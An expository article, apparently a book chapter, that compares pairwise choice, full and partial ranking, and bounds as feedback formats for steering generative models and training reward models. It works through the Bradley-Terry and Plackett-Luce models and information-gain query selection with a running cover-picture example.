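# Ranking, partial ranking, pairwise choice and bounds as ways to steer a generative model

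## Steering a generative model by answering questions about its outputs

A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new content of the same kind, such as pictures or text. Most people guide one with a prompt, a description in words of what they want. A person can also steer the model by answering questions about its outputs, and a system uses each answer to decide what to make or show next. The person might choose between two outputs (pairwise choice), order every output on the screen from best to worst (full ranking), order only the best few (partial ranking), or set targets and limits on measurable properties such as how realistic a picture looks (bounds). These four feedback formats differ in how much a system can learn from one answer and how much effort the answer takes.

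These methods are useful because prompting often fails even when the model can make the picture the user wants. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a model cannot produce from what it can produce but the user fails to reach. To isolate the second problem, they showed people pictures that a model had generated and gave them five attempts per picture to reproduce it by prompting the same model. Across ten text-to-image models and 554 goal images, annotators called the reproductions unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first in only 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no progress. The researchers then let people type one prompt and choose among suggested images, and they report a more than twofold improvement over prompting. Choosing does not account for all of that gain, because they had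 also used simulated users to train the system that picked the suggestions.

### The loop

People can often recognise a closer picture after they have run out of words for describing it. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes MultiBO, a steering system that builds on this observation and illustrates the loop well. The person starts from the best image that prompting has produced. MultiBO generates several variants of it by altering the image model's internal features within a limited family of distortions. The person picks the one or few variants closest to the picture in mind. The system uses that choice to update a statistical estimate of how satisfied the person would be with any image in its range, including images not yet shown, and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. A selection rule then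 uses the estimate to propose the next set of variants. The process repeats until it reaches a limit on the number of questions, typically about 50.

The set of outputs on the screen in one round is a query. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes the same cycle in general terms and emphasizes the step of turning the sampled outputs into a display, which engineers tend to treat as a detail. It notes that the quality of the answers depends on how the display looks and what the person can do with it.

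Other systems change parts of this loop. *ParamExplorer* (2025) applies it to generative art, where a program makes drawings from a set of numerical parameters. The user scores each drawing, and the system proposes new parameters. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), 64 participants alternated between answering visual questions and generating images, favouring questions in the early rounds and generation later. Only about 13% of their interactions were direct edits to the written requirements. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026) describes an image system that locks a feature if the opening prompt already specifies it, or if the system's best guess for it stays the same over a set number of rounds. The system then uses its remaining questions on other features.

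A steering system can search existing outputs or a set of possible settings instead of generating new outputs in each round. For example, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) suggests using a learned preference score to choose among colour themes, text sizes and layouts.

### One person's output, or a model of everyone's taste

The same kind of answer can serve two purposes. In personal steering, which covers every system described so far, the answers help one person get one output now. In reward-model training, a developer gathers answers from many people and fits a reward model, a program that gives any output a single score. The developer then uses that score in place of human judgement to train the generative model.

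Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes preference data collection as a large commercial operation, in which a contract of about $500,000 counts as a smaller one and deliveries may run for six weeks. Shi recounts that annotators for InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Midjourney and most other popular image generators offer several pictures for each request. The user picks one to keep, and according to Lambert, the companies also train on those choices.

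The two purposes place different demands on a format. A person steering towards a single picture will answer a few dozen questions at most, waits between rounds, and has only their own taste to convey. The system can choose each query based on the previous answer, and it succeeds if the person ends up with a picture they like. A company training a reward model pays for the answers and spreads their cost over everything the model will later produce. It also has to reconcile disagreements between annotators, whereas with one user the only possible conflicts are among that person's own answers. A slow but informative format might therefore suit the company and frustrate the individual, or the other way round.

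It matters whether evidence comes from personal steering or from reward-model training, because findings about paid annotators carry over only in part to someone steering for their own benefit. Annotators follow instructions about what to prefer and have no picture of their own in mind. The most direct comparison of the four formats, in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues at Stanford, 2025), concerns personal steering, as do the experiments of Rajagopalan and of Vafa. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) also concerns personal steering, although the "users" in its experiments were formulas and a language model imitating a person. InstructGPT's rankings and Lambert's account of annotation come from reward-model training.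 Statistical theory about what a choice or a ranking reveals applies to both settings, provided that people answer the way the theory assumes.

### Attributes, utility and noisy choice

An attribute is a property of an output that a person or program can score. Suppose a person wants a cover picture and a system has five candidates, each scored from 0 to 1 for realism and for colour vividness. The person's utility for each picture, a number representing how much they value it, appears beside the scores.

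| Image | Realism | Vividness | Utility | Chance of being picked as best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.06 |

Realism falls down the table as vividness rises, so no picture beats another on both attributes. All five therefore lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outputs where improving one attribute means losing some of another. A sixth picture with realism 0.55 and vividness 0.40 would lie off the frontier, since B and C each beat it on both attributes. If more realism and more vividness are always welcome, a system can discard such a picture without asking anybody. Which of the other five is best depends on the person as well as the scores, and this person wants a mostly realistic picture with some colour in it.

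The system has the attribute scores but must infer the utilities from people's answers. This requires an assumption about how utilities produce answers. The usual assumption is that people choose noisily, with the probability of picking an output proportional to the exponential of its utility.

P(pick i) = exp(uᵢ) / [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(u_K)]

Here K is the number of outputs in the query. Schacht and colleagues use this rule for choices among any number of images. With K = 2 it becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert describes as the standard basis for reward models. The last column of the table applies the rule to the five pictures. The person is more likely to choose B than any other picture, but would still choose it less than half the time. Between B and C alone, they would choose B about 62% of the time, and between B and E, about 88%.

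Only differences between utilities matter, so adding 10 to every figure in the table would change nothing. Tripling every utility would widen the differences, and the person would then choose B over C about 82% of the time. The model therefore treats strong preferences and consistent answers as the same thing, which simplifies the mathematics but may not describe people accurately.

Suppose the system has narrowed the field to two equally likely possibilities: the user is the person in the table, or an opposite character who prefers vivid pictures, with utilities of 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 1 for A to E. The system shows B and D, and the user picks B. The person in the table would pick B 82% of the time and the opposite character only 18%, so the probability that the user is the person in the table rises from 50% to 82%. If the next query shows A and E and the user picks A, that probability rises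 to about 92%. The signal in an answer is this change in probability, so a query that both characters would answer the same way yields none, however carefully the user replies. This is why so much of the research concerns which outputs to show.

Real systems work with a continuous range of possible people, and their designers have to choose what form a utility can take. Schacht and colleagues treat it as a weighted sum of an output's features. Weights of 0.56 on realism and 0.44 on vividness would put the five pictures in the right order but get the gaps wrong. The gap between D and E would be almost four times the gap between B and C, although the person feels both differences equally. A system that allowed only weighted sums could therefore learn the right order and still misjudge how often the person would depart from it. Rajagopalan and colleagues impose no such formula on satisfaction,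 but their system has to learn more from each answer.

### The same person in four formats

Suppose that the person makes no slips, so that every answer follows the utilities exactly.

For a pairwise choice, the system shows two of the pictures at a time. The person picks B over D and C over A. Each answer takes one click and compares only the two pictures shown.

For a full ranking, the system shows all five outputs and the person answers B, C, A, D, E. This order doesn't indicate how large the utilities are, so someone who loved B and was indifferent to the rest could give the same answer.

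For a partial ranking of the best three, the person answers B, C, A. This places D and E below A but doesn't show which of the two is worse. In the shortest version, the person names only the best picture, B.

Bounds refer to attributes rather than particular pictures. The person might set soft bounds of 0.70 on realism and 0.40 on vividness, which they would like a picture to meet but don't require. They might also set hard bounds of 0.50 and 0.10, and reject any picture that falls below either. D and E fall below the hard bound on realism. A and C meet both hard bounds, but A misses the soft bound on vividness and C misses the one on realism, so only B meets all four. In Chen and colleagues' system, the person starts with a full set of bounds and then changes one bound in each round. If the hard bound on realism were 0.30 and the person disliked D, their entire answer would be to raise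 that bound to 0.50.

The utilities in the table determine the choices and rankings but not the bounds. A realism target of 0.72 would have worked as well as 0.70, and the table does not specify how bad a picture must be to become unacceptable. Bounds can therefore convey information that an ordering leaves out, but they also require the person to express numerically a preference they may recognize only when looking at pictures.

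### Where the advocates part

The clearest disagreement is over which format gets people to the output they want. One measure of this is the utility ratio, which is the utility of the best output the person has seen divided by that of the best output available. If the person in the example had seen only A, C and D, the ratio would be 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. A format can score well on this measure even if the system's estimate of the person's preferences remains crude, as long as the person sees B.

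Advocates also disagree about which format gives the most information for the effort, measured in seconds or by the person's own rating. A full ranking of five pictures settles all ten pairs among them and a pairwise choice settles one, but this comparison means little without knowing how long each takes. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that relative judgements come naturally but convey less than absolute ones, which are harder to collect. Rajagopalan and colleagues expect that choosing from a larger set will reduce the number of queries with only a slight increase in mental load. Defenders of pairwise choice doubt that the increase stays slight as the set grows.

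Both disputes depend partly on whether people answer consistently. The noisy-choice rule assumes that a person has fixed utilities and that every question format measures those same utilities. Lambert gives several reasons to doubt this: preferences change with experience, the visual layout of the options influences the choice, and letting people choose among more than two options may itself change the result. If the person in the example would rank B first but pick C when the two appear side by side, the two formats are measuring different things, and using the same formula to count the signal in each would be misleading.

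## The case for choosing between two outputs

In a pairwise choice, the person makes one judgement about two outputs on the screen. They don't have to know what the attributes are called, decide what a realism score of 0.70 looks like, or keep five pictures in mind at once.

Advocates usually argue for pairwise choice by contrasting it with numerical scoring. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, a 2020 paper on evaluating chatbots, argues that people who score conversations one at a time have to hold the same standard throughout, while picking the better of two only requires judging those two. If someone's scale drifts during a session, they might give a picture 7 early on and 6 later, but they can still choose the same picture from a given pair. According to *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR* (2024), a paper on search systems that write their own answers,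 assessors also agree more closely when they compare answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes scoring as more mentally demanding than comparing and more prone to inconsistency between annotators.

A small study supports the claim that comparing pairs is easy but casts doubt on whether it is more efficient than comparing larger sets. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users trained a simulated robot twice, once by comparing pairs of its movements and once by comparing groups of them in an interactive display. They rated the pairwise interface easier to use and the group interface more efficient and more useful. All but one gave more preferences through the group interface, and the error rate was lower. In seven of ten sessions, the group interface also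 produced the better robot for the same time spent giving feedback.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Pairwise choice also has a simple mathematical model, the Bradley-Terry model introduced earlier:

P(i over j) = exp(uᵢ) / [exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))]

In the cover-picture example, B's utility is 0.5 higher than C's. Since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, the probability that the person picks B over C is 1/(1 + 0.61), or about 0.62.

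With the same numbers, the odds of B over C are exp(0.5), or 1.65 to 1, and so are the odds of C over A. Multiplying them gives odds of 2.72 to 1 for B over A, a probability of 73%, even if the person has never seen those two together. A system can therefore place many outputs on one scale without asking about every pair.

To fit the model, the system starts with a guess at each utility and adjusts the guesses to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Choices that the model considered less likely lead to larger adjustments. If the model gives B a 0.62 probability of beating C and the person picks B, that choice raises B's estimated utility relative to C's by an amount proportional to 0.38. If the person picks C, it lowers B's estimated utility relative to C's by an amount proportional to 0.62.

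### Which pair to show

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pairwise choice has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit, as Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. Ten choices can separate at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible tastes, and only if the person makes no mistakes and every question halves the remaining possibilities. The number of bits per second depends on how fast people choose. Because each choice carries so little information, advocates of the format have put a lot of work into selecting the pairs.

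One influential method comes from Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, who studied robots that learn how a person wants them to move. They score each possible question by its expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | person)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which peaks at one bit when p is 0.5. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's utilities were known exactly, averaged over the system's distribution of possible utilities. A good question has a high first term and a low second term, so the system can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

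The user in the earlier example is equally likely to be the realist, who wants a mostly realistic picture, or the realist's opposite. Four possible questions score as follows in that example.

| Pair shown | Chance the realist picks the first | Chance the opposite character does | System's uncertainty (bits) | Person's own uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
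| A and E | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| B and A | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| B and an exact copy of B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Of the ten pairs in the example, the choice between B and D gives the most information, but only about a third of a bit. The choice between B and A gives almost none because both characters lean towards B.

The last row shows why the second term matters. An older selection rule, volume removal, picks the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate tastes. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical options get the highest possible score under this rule, whereas information gain gives them a score of zero. For pairs, volume removal scores a question highest when the expected answers split evenly, and they do when a picture is shown beside its own copy. The rule had worked in practice only because the optimisation software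 tended to settle on other, more useful questions. Near-copies are also a problem. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which divides the range neatly but which nobody could answer by watching.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with 15 people using two simulations and 12 people using a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in a shuffled order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every setting. In both simulations, they also less often reported being unable to tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions. The study shows that even the easiest format can be hard to answer when the pair is badly chosen, but it gives no evidence for pairs over rankings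 because it only compared ways of picking pairs.

The researchers also derived a rule for when to stop asking questions. The system assigns each possible question a penalty, for example for the time it takes, and stops when no question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty.

### Tournaments and designs made in advance

Developers often draw pairs at random when training reward models. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) measured how much accuracy is lost this way by simulating judgements on 100 items with known values and correlating each method's estimates with those values. Their own method, Swiss InfoGain, draws on the Swiss system in chess, which pairs players with similar running scores in each round. It gives priority to pairs with a large p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins.

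Swiss InfoGain was compared with two main alternatives. One fits the Bradley-Terry model to random pairs, and the other, Borda-Copeland, compares every item with every other and counts the wins. Borda-Copeland takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 items and reached a correlation of about 0.96. Swiss InfoGain beat both with about 550 comparisons, a ninth of what Borda-Copeland used. A second experiment varied the budget from 500 to 20,000 comparisons and averaged 100 runs. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while Borda-Copeland took more than 15,000 to overtake it clearly and random pairs took more than 17,500. The two experiments differ on how many comparisons Swiss InfoGain uses, so the ninefold saving is less certain than the finding that random pairs are wasteful.

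No people took part, which matters because the rule favours evenly matched pairs, where p(1 − p) is highest. People find these pairs hardest, but a simulated judge answers them as readily as any others. Favouring them makes sense for placing items on a scale, since under the Bradley-Terry model the answer is most sensitive to a small change in the utility gap when that gap is near zero. But the rule leaves out the second term in Bıyık's measure, so it doesn't account for how hard a pair is for a person to judge. Even 550 comparisons is also about ten times what a person steering towards one picture would tolerate, though that person needs only the best item, not a score for all 100.

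For personal steering, Schacht and colleagues chose the questions before collecting any answers. Their method comes from optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that plans measurements to make the resulting estimate as accurate as possible. Before the first answer, the system has no information about the person's taste and treats every option as equally likely to win. The information from a pair then depends on a quarter of the squared difference between the two outputs' features. A and E differ by 0.70 on each attribute and B and D by 0.35, so comparing A and E gives four times as much information. The table above puts B and D first because, in that example, the system has already narrowed the user down to two characters, whose favourites are B and D. Pairs that differ widely are good opening questions, and closer pairs become useful as the system gathers answers. Schacht and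 colleagues also describe a version that updates the design after each batch of answers.

Their tests used choices among four images, so the results say more about how to select a query than about whether it should be a pair. The system built each image prompt in six steps, and a language model playing the user picked the best of four images at every step. After 50 rounds, or 300 choices, the designed queries let the system predict 60.4% of the simulated user's later choices, against 51.1% for random queries and 25% for guessing. Results varied widely across the ten styles the simulated user was told to prefer. Designed queries did better by 28 percentage points for cyberpunk but worse by 23 for forest, and they did worse in three styles altogether. They held up better than random queries when there were fewer choices to learn from, which is more relevant to a person with limited patience.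 The researchers also show images from one participant in a preliminary human study, but give no accuracy figures for it.

### Ties, slight preferences and sliders

A plain choice doesn't record how strongly the person prefers the winner. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that training a model on such choices tends to produce high median performance rather than high average performance. A change that makes most outputs slightly better and a few much worse would win most comparisons. Several researchers have therefore tried to get more information from each pair while keeping the question simple.

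The smallest addition is a third answer, "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model it with a threshold δ, the smallest difference that the person notices:

P(i over j) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ − (uᵢ − uⱼ))]

P(about equal) = [exp(2δ) − 1] × P(i over j) × P(j over i)

With δ at 1, the value used in the simulations, the person in the example would pick B over C 38% of the time, pick C 18% and call them equal 44%. For B and E, the chance of a tie falls to 22%. Allowing ties raises the most information one answer can give from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. It also reduced the number of wrong answers in the simulations.

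Annotators can also grade how much better the preferred response is. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, describe how the developers of Meta's Llama 3 language model asked annotators to mark a preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. The developers then merged the two strongest grades and threw away the others. Liu and colleagues propose keeping every grade and converting it to a number. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of people would prefer the response, and a tie would mean 50%. Training then works as it does for ordinary choices, with these fractions in place of 0 and 1.

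The researchers tested the idea on two small language models. On a benchmark unlike the training data, the Llama-based reward model picked the better response 76.7% of the time after training on plain choices, 80.2% with ties added and 81.0% with five grades. The Gemma-based one improved from 82.4% to 85.8% with ties and gained almost nothing more from five grades. Most of the benefit came from allowing ties. However, the researchers generated all the labels from a larger reward model, so that the grades matched its probabilities on average. Human annotators may use "slightly better" less consistently. The definition also needs adapting for personal steering, where there is no population to poll. For one person, "slightly better" could mean that they would choose the picture three times in four, a utility difference of about 1.1, which is close to the gap between B and A.

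Wilde and colleagues replaced the grades with a slider. The person sees two options and drags the slider towards the one they prefer, moving it further for a stronger preference. In the simplest version of their model, the slider's position is the utility difference divided by the largest difference available. The largest difference in the example is 2.0, between B and E, so the person would move the slider a quarter of the way towards B when comparing it with C, and three quarters when comparing it with D. A plain choice shows only which option has the higher utility, while an exact slider position also shows the size of the difference relative to the largest one.

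In simulated driving tasks with 20 questions selected by information gain, the learned preference weights matched the true weights more closely with the slider (0.86, where 1 is perfect) than with a choice that included an "about equal" option (0.77). The behaviour the system then selected reached 100% of the best achievable value with the slider, compared with 97% for the choice. This gain was much smaller because the choice was already close to the maximum.

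Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which participants taught a robot to serve a drink. After ten questions, the slider gave significantly better predictions of each person's later slider answers. But participants found it slightly harder than choosing, did not rate it as more expressive, and were not significantly happier with the robot's final behaviour. The researchers consider faster learning worth the extra difficulty. For someone who only wants a good result, the plain choice with a tie option seems preferable, since the better estimate did not clearly improve what the robot did. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a more complex task might reveal a difference.

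### Two hard pairs

Suppose the system shows the person picture B beside a near-copy with slightly warmer light. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), annotators can spend a long time on a comparison when the responses are nearly alike. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a nearly even split for such a pair, so the person puts the most effort into a choice that provides almost no information about their preferences.

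Advocates can reply that a well-designed system wouldn't ask people to choose between nearly equal pictures. Selecting pairs by information gain tends to avoid such questions, an "about equal" button lets the person skip them quickly, and a wrong answer does little harm because the pictures are almost equally good. These replies work best early on. As steering succeeds, the remaining candidates grow more alike, and the system has to ask about small differences or stop. The stopping rule handles this in principle, but it depends on an accurate model of which differences the person can see. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the user. Two pictures may have very different attribute scores and look the same to the person, or have nearly identical scores and differ in the one detail the person cares about.

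Suppose the system shows D and E, which both fall below the person's hard bound on realism. Their utilities differ by 0.5, so the person picks D with probability 0.62, the same as the probability of picking B over C. Because the model uses only differences in utility, this choice between two unacceptable pictures looks the same as the choice between two good ones. *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR* identifies this as a weakness of pairwise evaluation, since comparing one bad response with another can't reveal that a system is failing completely.

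If the system works with attributes, the choice of D still points towards more realism, but only weakly. The realist and the opposite character both prefer D to E, so the choice would barely help to tell them apart.

A better reply is to include a known good output in the comparison. The search study used passages already judged relevant, and a steering system could keep the person's best picture so far on the screen and compare each new candidate with it, so that a bad candidate loses. This works only once the person has found something acceptable. The person can also repair one of the bad outputs, though few people could do this as easily with a picture as with text. Jiang and colleagues count such editing as a special case of pairwise comparison, because the edited version automatically beats the original.

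The remaining option is a "neither" button. It solves the problem directly but makes the format somewhat less simple, because the person now has to decide whether each picture is good enough on its own as well as which is better.

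## The case for ranking every output

A person who picks the best of five pictures has to look at all five. Advocates of full ranking argue that looking takes most of the effort, so a system should collect the whole order while the person still has the pictures in mind. A ranking of k outputs gives k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or ten for five pictures and 36 for nine, all from one look at the same set. Asking about the ten pairs one at a time would mean showing 20 pictures, since each of the five would appear four times. The person might also care more about realism by the last pair than at the first.

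A ranking of five pictures orders ten pairs, but some of those pairs follow from others. A person who puts B above C and C above A has already put B above A. With well-chosen questions, seven pairwise choices are always enough to sort five pictures, and 19 are enough for nine. One ranking of five thus replaces about seven choices, and it saves effort only if sorting the pictures on one screen is faster than answering seven separate questions.

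### The probability of a ranking

The Plackett-Luce model extends the noisy-choice rule from a single choice to a whole order. It treats the person as picking the best output on the screen, setting it aside, picking the best of what is left, and so on until one output remains. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these picks:

P(ranking) = exp(u₁)/[exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(u_K)] × exp(u₂)/[exp(u₂) + … + exp(u_K)] × … × exp(u_K₋₁)/[exp(u_K₋₁) + exp(u_K)]

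Here u₁ is the utility of the output the person ranks first, u₂ that of the second, and so on. With two outputs, only one factor remains, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. The steps for the person in the example, who ranks the pictures B, C, A, D, E, are as follows.

| Pictures left | Pick | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | B | 7.39 / 17.24 | 0.429 |
| A, C, D, E | C | 4.48 / 9.85 | 0.455 |
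| A, D, E | A | 2.72 / 5.37 | 0.506 |
| D, E | D | 1.65 / 2.65 | 0.622 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 6%. No other order of the five pictures is more likely, and the reverse order has a probability of 0.04%. But a person with these utilities usually makes at least one mistake, most often by swapping two neighbours. If the person had no preferences, each of the 120 orders would have a probability of 0.8%.

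An improbable ranking can still be informative, because the system learns from how much more probable the ranking is under one taste than under another. The opposite character, who prefers vivid pictures, would give the ranking B, C, A, D, E only 0.18% of the time, about 1/34 as often as the realist. If the system starts by assigning the two characters equal probability, this ranking raises the probability of the realist from 50% to 97%. The two pairwise choices in the earlier example raised it to 92%.

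The model also implies that rankings and pairs measure the same utilities. If the person ranked the five pictures many times, they would place B above C in 62% of the rankings, and they would choose B equally often if shown only B and C. Developers rely on this property when they break rankings into pairs.

### InstructGPT

The best-known use of full ranking is OpenAI's training of the reward model for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). A team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, a format the researchers chose to collect comparisons faster. Each prompt supplied between six and 36 pairs, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts produced about ten times as many pairs as prompts.

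When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as though each came from a separate judgement, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training answers too closely and predicting new ones poorly. The pairs from one ranking are highly correlated. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so training adjusted the model to the same response eight times.

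The researchers fixed this by treating all the pairs from a prompt as one item in the training batch. They divided the prompt's total error by its number of pairs, so that a ranking of nine responses didn't count six times as much as a ranking of four. Accuracy on comparisons held back from training improved considerably. The change also reduced computation, because the model scored each response once instead of once for every pair it appeared in.

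Shi lists six ways of collecting feedback, including one other ranking interface. This interface shows a map of situations that a simulated agent has been in. The user circles clusters of situations with similar value and types in the order of the clusters. That system also converts the order into pairs.

InstructGPT shows that rankings can train a useful reward model at commercial scale. But Ouyang and colleagues compared two ways of training on rankings, so their result doesn't show that rankings beat pairs collected one at a time.

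### Fitting the whole ranking or its pairs

When a developer breaks a ranking into pairs, the calculation no longer reflects that the pairs came from a single order. Multiplying the ten Bradley-Terry probabilities for the order B, C, A, D, E gives 3.5%, compared with 6.1% under the Plackett-Luce model. The first figure is lower because treating the pairs as independent gives some probability to circular answers, such as B over C, C over A and A over B. Only 120 of the 1,024 ways to answer ten pairwise questions form an order.

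Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared fitting whole rankings with splitting each ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT did. They assumed that utility is a weighted sum of known features and that people rank exactly as the Plackett-Luce model describes. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true weights as rankings accumulate. When there are many rankings, fitting them whole gives estimates that vary less around the true weights than splitting the same rankings into pairs.

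The researchers checked this in simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings. As the number of rankings grew, the whole-ranking method had a smaller error than the pairwise method for rankings of both four and nine outputs, and the gap was larger for nine. Their theory is less clear about small samples, because the error limit they could prove for the whole-ranking method grows with the square of the number of outputs ranked, while the limit for pairs does not. They suspect that this reflects a loose proof rather than a weakness in the method.

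The gain in efficiency also depends on how people sort. Someone might first pull out the best and worst pictures and then arrange the rest, but the Plackett-Luce formula assumes a different series of choices. Fitting pairs is less affected because it only requires each pair to follow the Bradley-Terry rule, however the person arrived at the order.

Zhu and colleagues also found that an accurate estimate of utility doesn't guarantee a good output. In a problem they constructed with four options, a system that picks the option with the highest estimated utility falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it collects, because an option that people rarely compared can get the highest estimate by luck. If the system instead lowers its estimates for options with little data, the shortfall shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The same problem affects rankings, so a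 steering system that collects them still needs to be cautious about outputs unlike any the person has ranked.

### Telling different tastes apart

Rankings can also reveal a mixture of tastes that pairwise answers hide. Of three cover pictures, A is realistic, E is vivid and C is in between. In one group of people, half rank them A, C, E and half rank them E, C, A. In another group, half rank them C, A, E and half rank them E, A, C. Both groups split evenly on every pair, so their pairwise totals are identical and only the rankings show that their tastes differ.

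If random members of either group choose between two of the pictures, their answers split evenly for every pair, as they would among people with no preference. Even a million of these choices would not help a system tell the groups apart. It could do so immediately from rankings, because the first group always puts C in the middle and the second group never does.

Noise reduces the difference but does not remove it. If each person's first, second and third choices have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, every pair still splits evenly, but under the Plackett-Luce model C is in the middle of 51% of the first group's rankings and 24% of the second's. People with no preference would put it there a third of the time.

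A developer would want to know which group they had. C is a safe compromise for the first group, since it is everyone's second choice. In the second group, half like C best and half like it least.

A developer who fits a single taste to the mixture gets a misleading answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that anonymous preferences cannot reveal the average utility of an output across people who differ. It also finds that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, favours responses according to their Borda count, which reflects how often each response beats the others. The three pictures have the same Borda count in both groups above, so they would look equally good.

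The pairwise answers fail here because nothing links them to each other. If the system knew that the same person had answered all three questions, it could rebuild that person's ranking from the pairs. The argument therefore applies more to reward-model training than to personal steering, where every answer comes from the same user. Even so, *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) points out that one person can have more than one taste, and gives the example of a driver who is usually timid but drives more aggressively when in a hurry.

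Myers and colleagues built a system that learns several tastes at once from rankings of robot movements. They first tested it on 100 simulated pairs of people with different tastes, who each ranked six movements at a time. The system's error fell over 15 rankings when it allowed for two tastes, but the typical error barely changed when it assumed only one.

They then ran two studies with people. In one, 24 participants ranked landings by a simulated spacecraft. For each ranking, they were instructed either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and the system wasn't told which. In the other, 26 participants worked in pairs and ranked ways a robot could put a banana on a shelf, and the system wasn't told which of the two had answered. The system learned faster when questions were chosen by expected information gain than when they were chosen at random. In the spacecraft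 study, nine or ten questions chosen by information gain did as well as 15 random ones.

Both studies show that a system can learn mixed tastes from rankings. Every question in them was a ranking of six, so they don't show that people would have done worse with pairs, and the case against pairs rests on the mathematics.

### How long the ranking has to be

Rankings of three outputs can distinguish the two groups above, but they cannot distinguish every mixture. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example of two populations they cannot tell apart, using four responses, which could be a warm portrait, a cool portrait, a warm landscape and a cool landscape. Everyone in both populations prefers portraits to landscapes. In the first population, half the people prefer the warm version of both and half prefer the cool version of both. In the second, half prefer warm portraits and cool landscapes,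 and half prefer cool portraits and warm landscapes.

Any three of these four pictures include both versions of only one subject. A ranking of three can therefore show that people disagree about portraits or about landscapes, but only a ranking of all four shows how the two disagreements are related.

Li and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer outputs cannot distinguish some mixtures of k tastes, so two tastes need rankings of at least four outputs. Myers and colleagues use a guarantee from the same earlier research that rankings of six outputs are enough for two tastes. This guarantee is "generic", meaning that it does not cover exceptional mixtures.

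The later paper *MoPLEx* also trains language models on whole rankings. In a test with artificial data, Li and colleagues trained a small language model to sort rankings into two, three or four groups by taste. With pairs, the model did no better than guessing when there were three or four groups, but with longer rankings it recovered them.

On two preference datasets, the method improved grouping accuracy by 43.7% and the accuracy of predicted rankings by 15.2%, on average, over simpler methods. In one dataset, the "tastes" included helpfulness and truthfulness. The simpler methods included a single Plackett-Luce model and a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, so the averages combine the benefit of allowing several tastes with the benefit of using longer rankings.

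Li and colleagues also lengthened short rankings without asking anyone to rank more. They had a language model write additional responses and placed these below the ones that annotators had ranked. Tripling the length improved performance by 4.6%. This method assumes that the added responses are worse, which was mostly right in their data, since an automatic scorer rated over 81% of them below the existing ones. The assumption suits personal steering much less well, because the system is trying to generate better pictures than those already on the screen.

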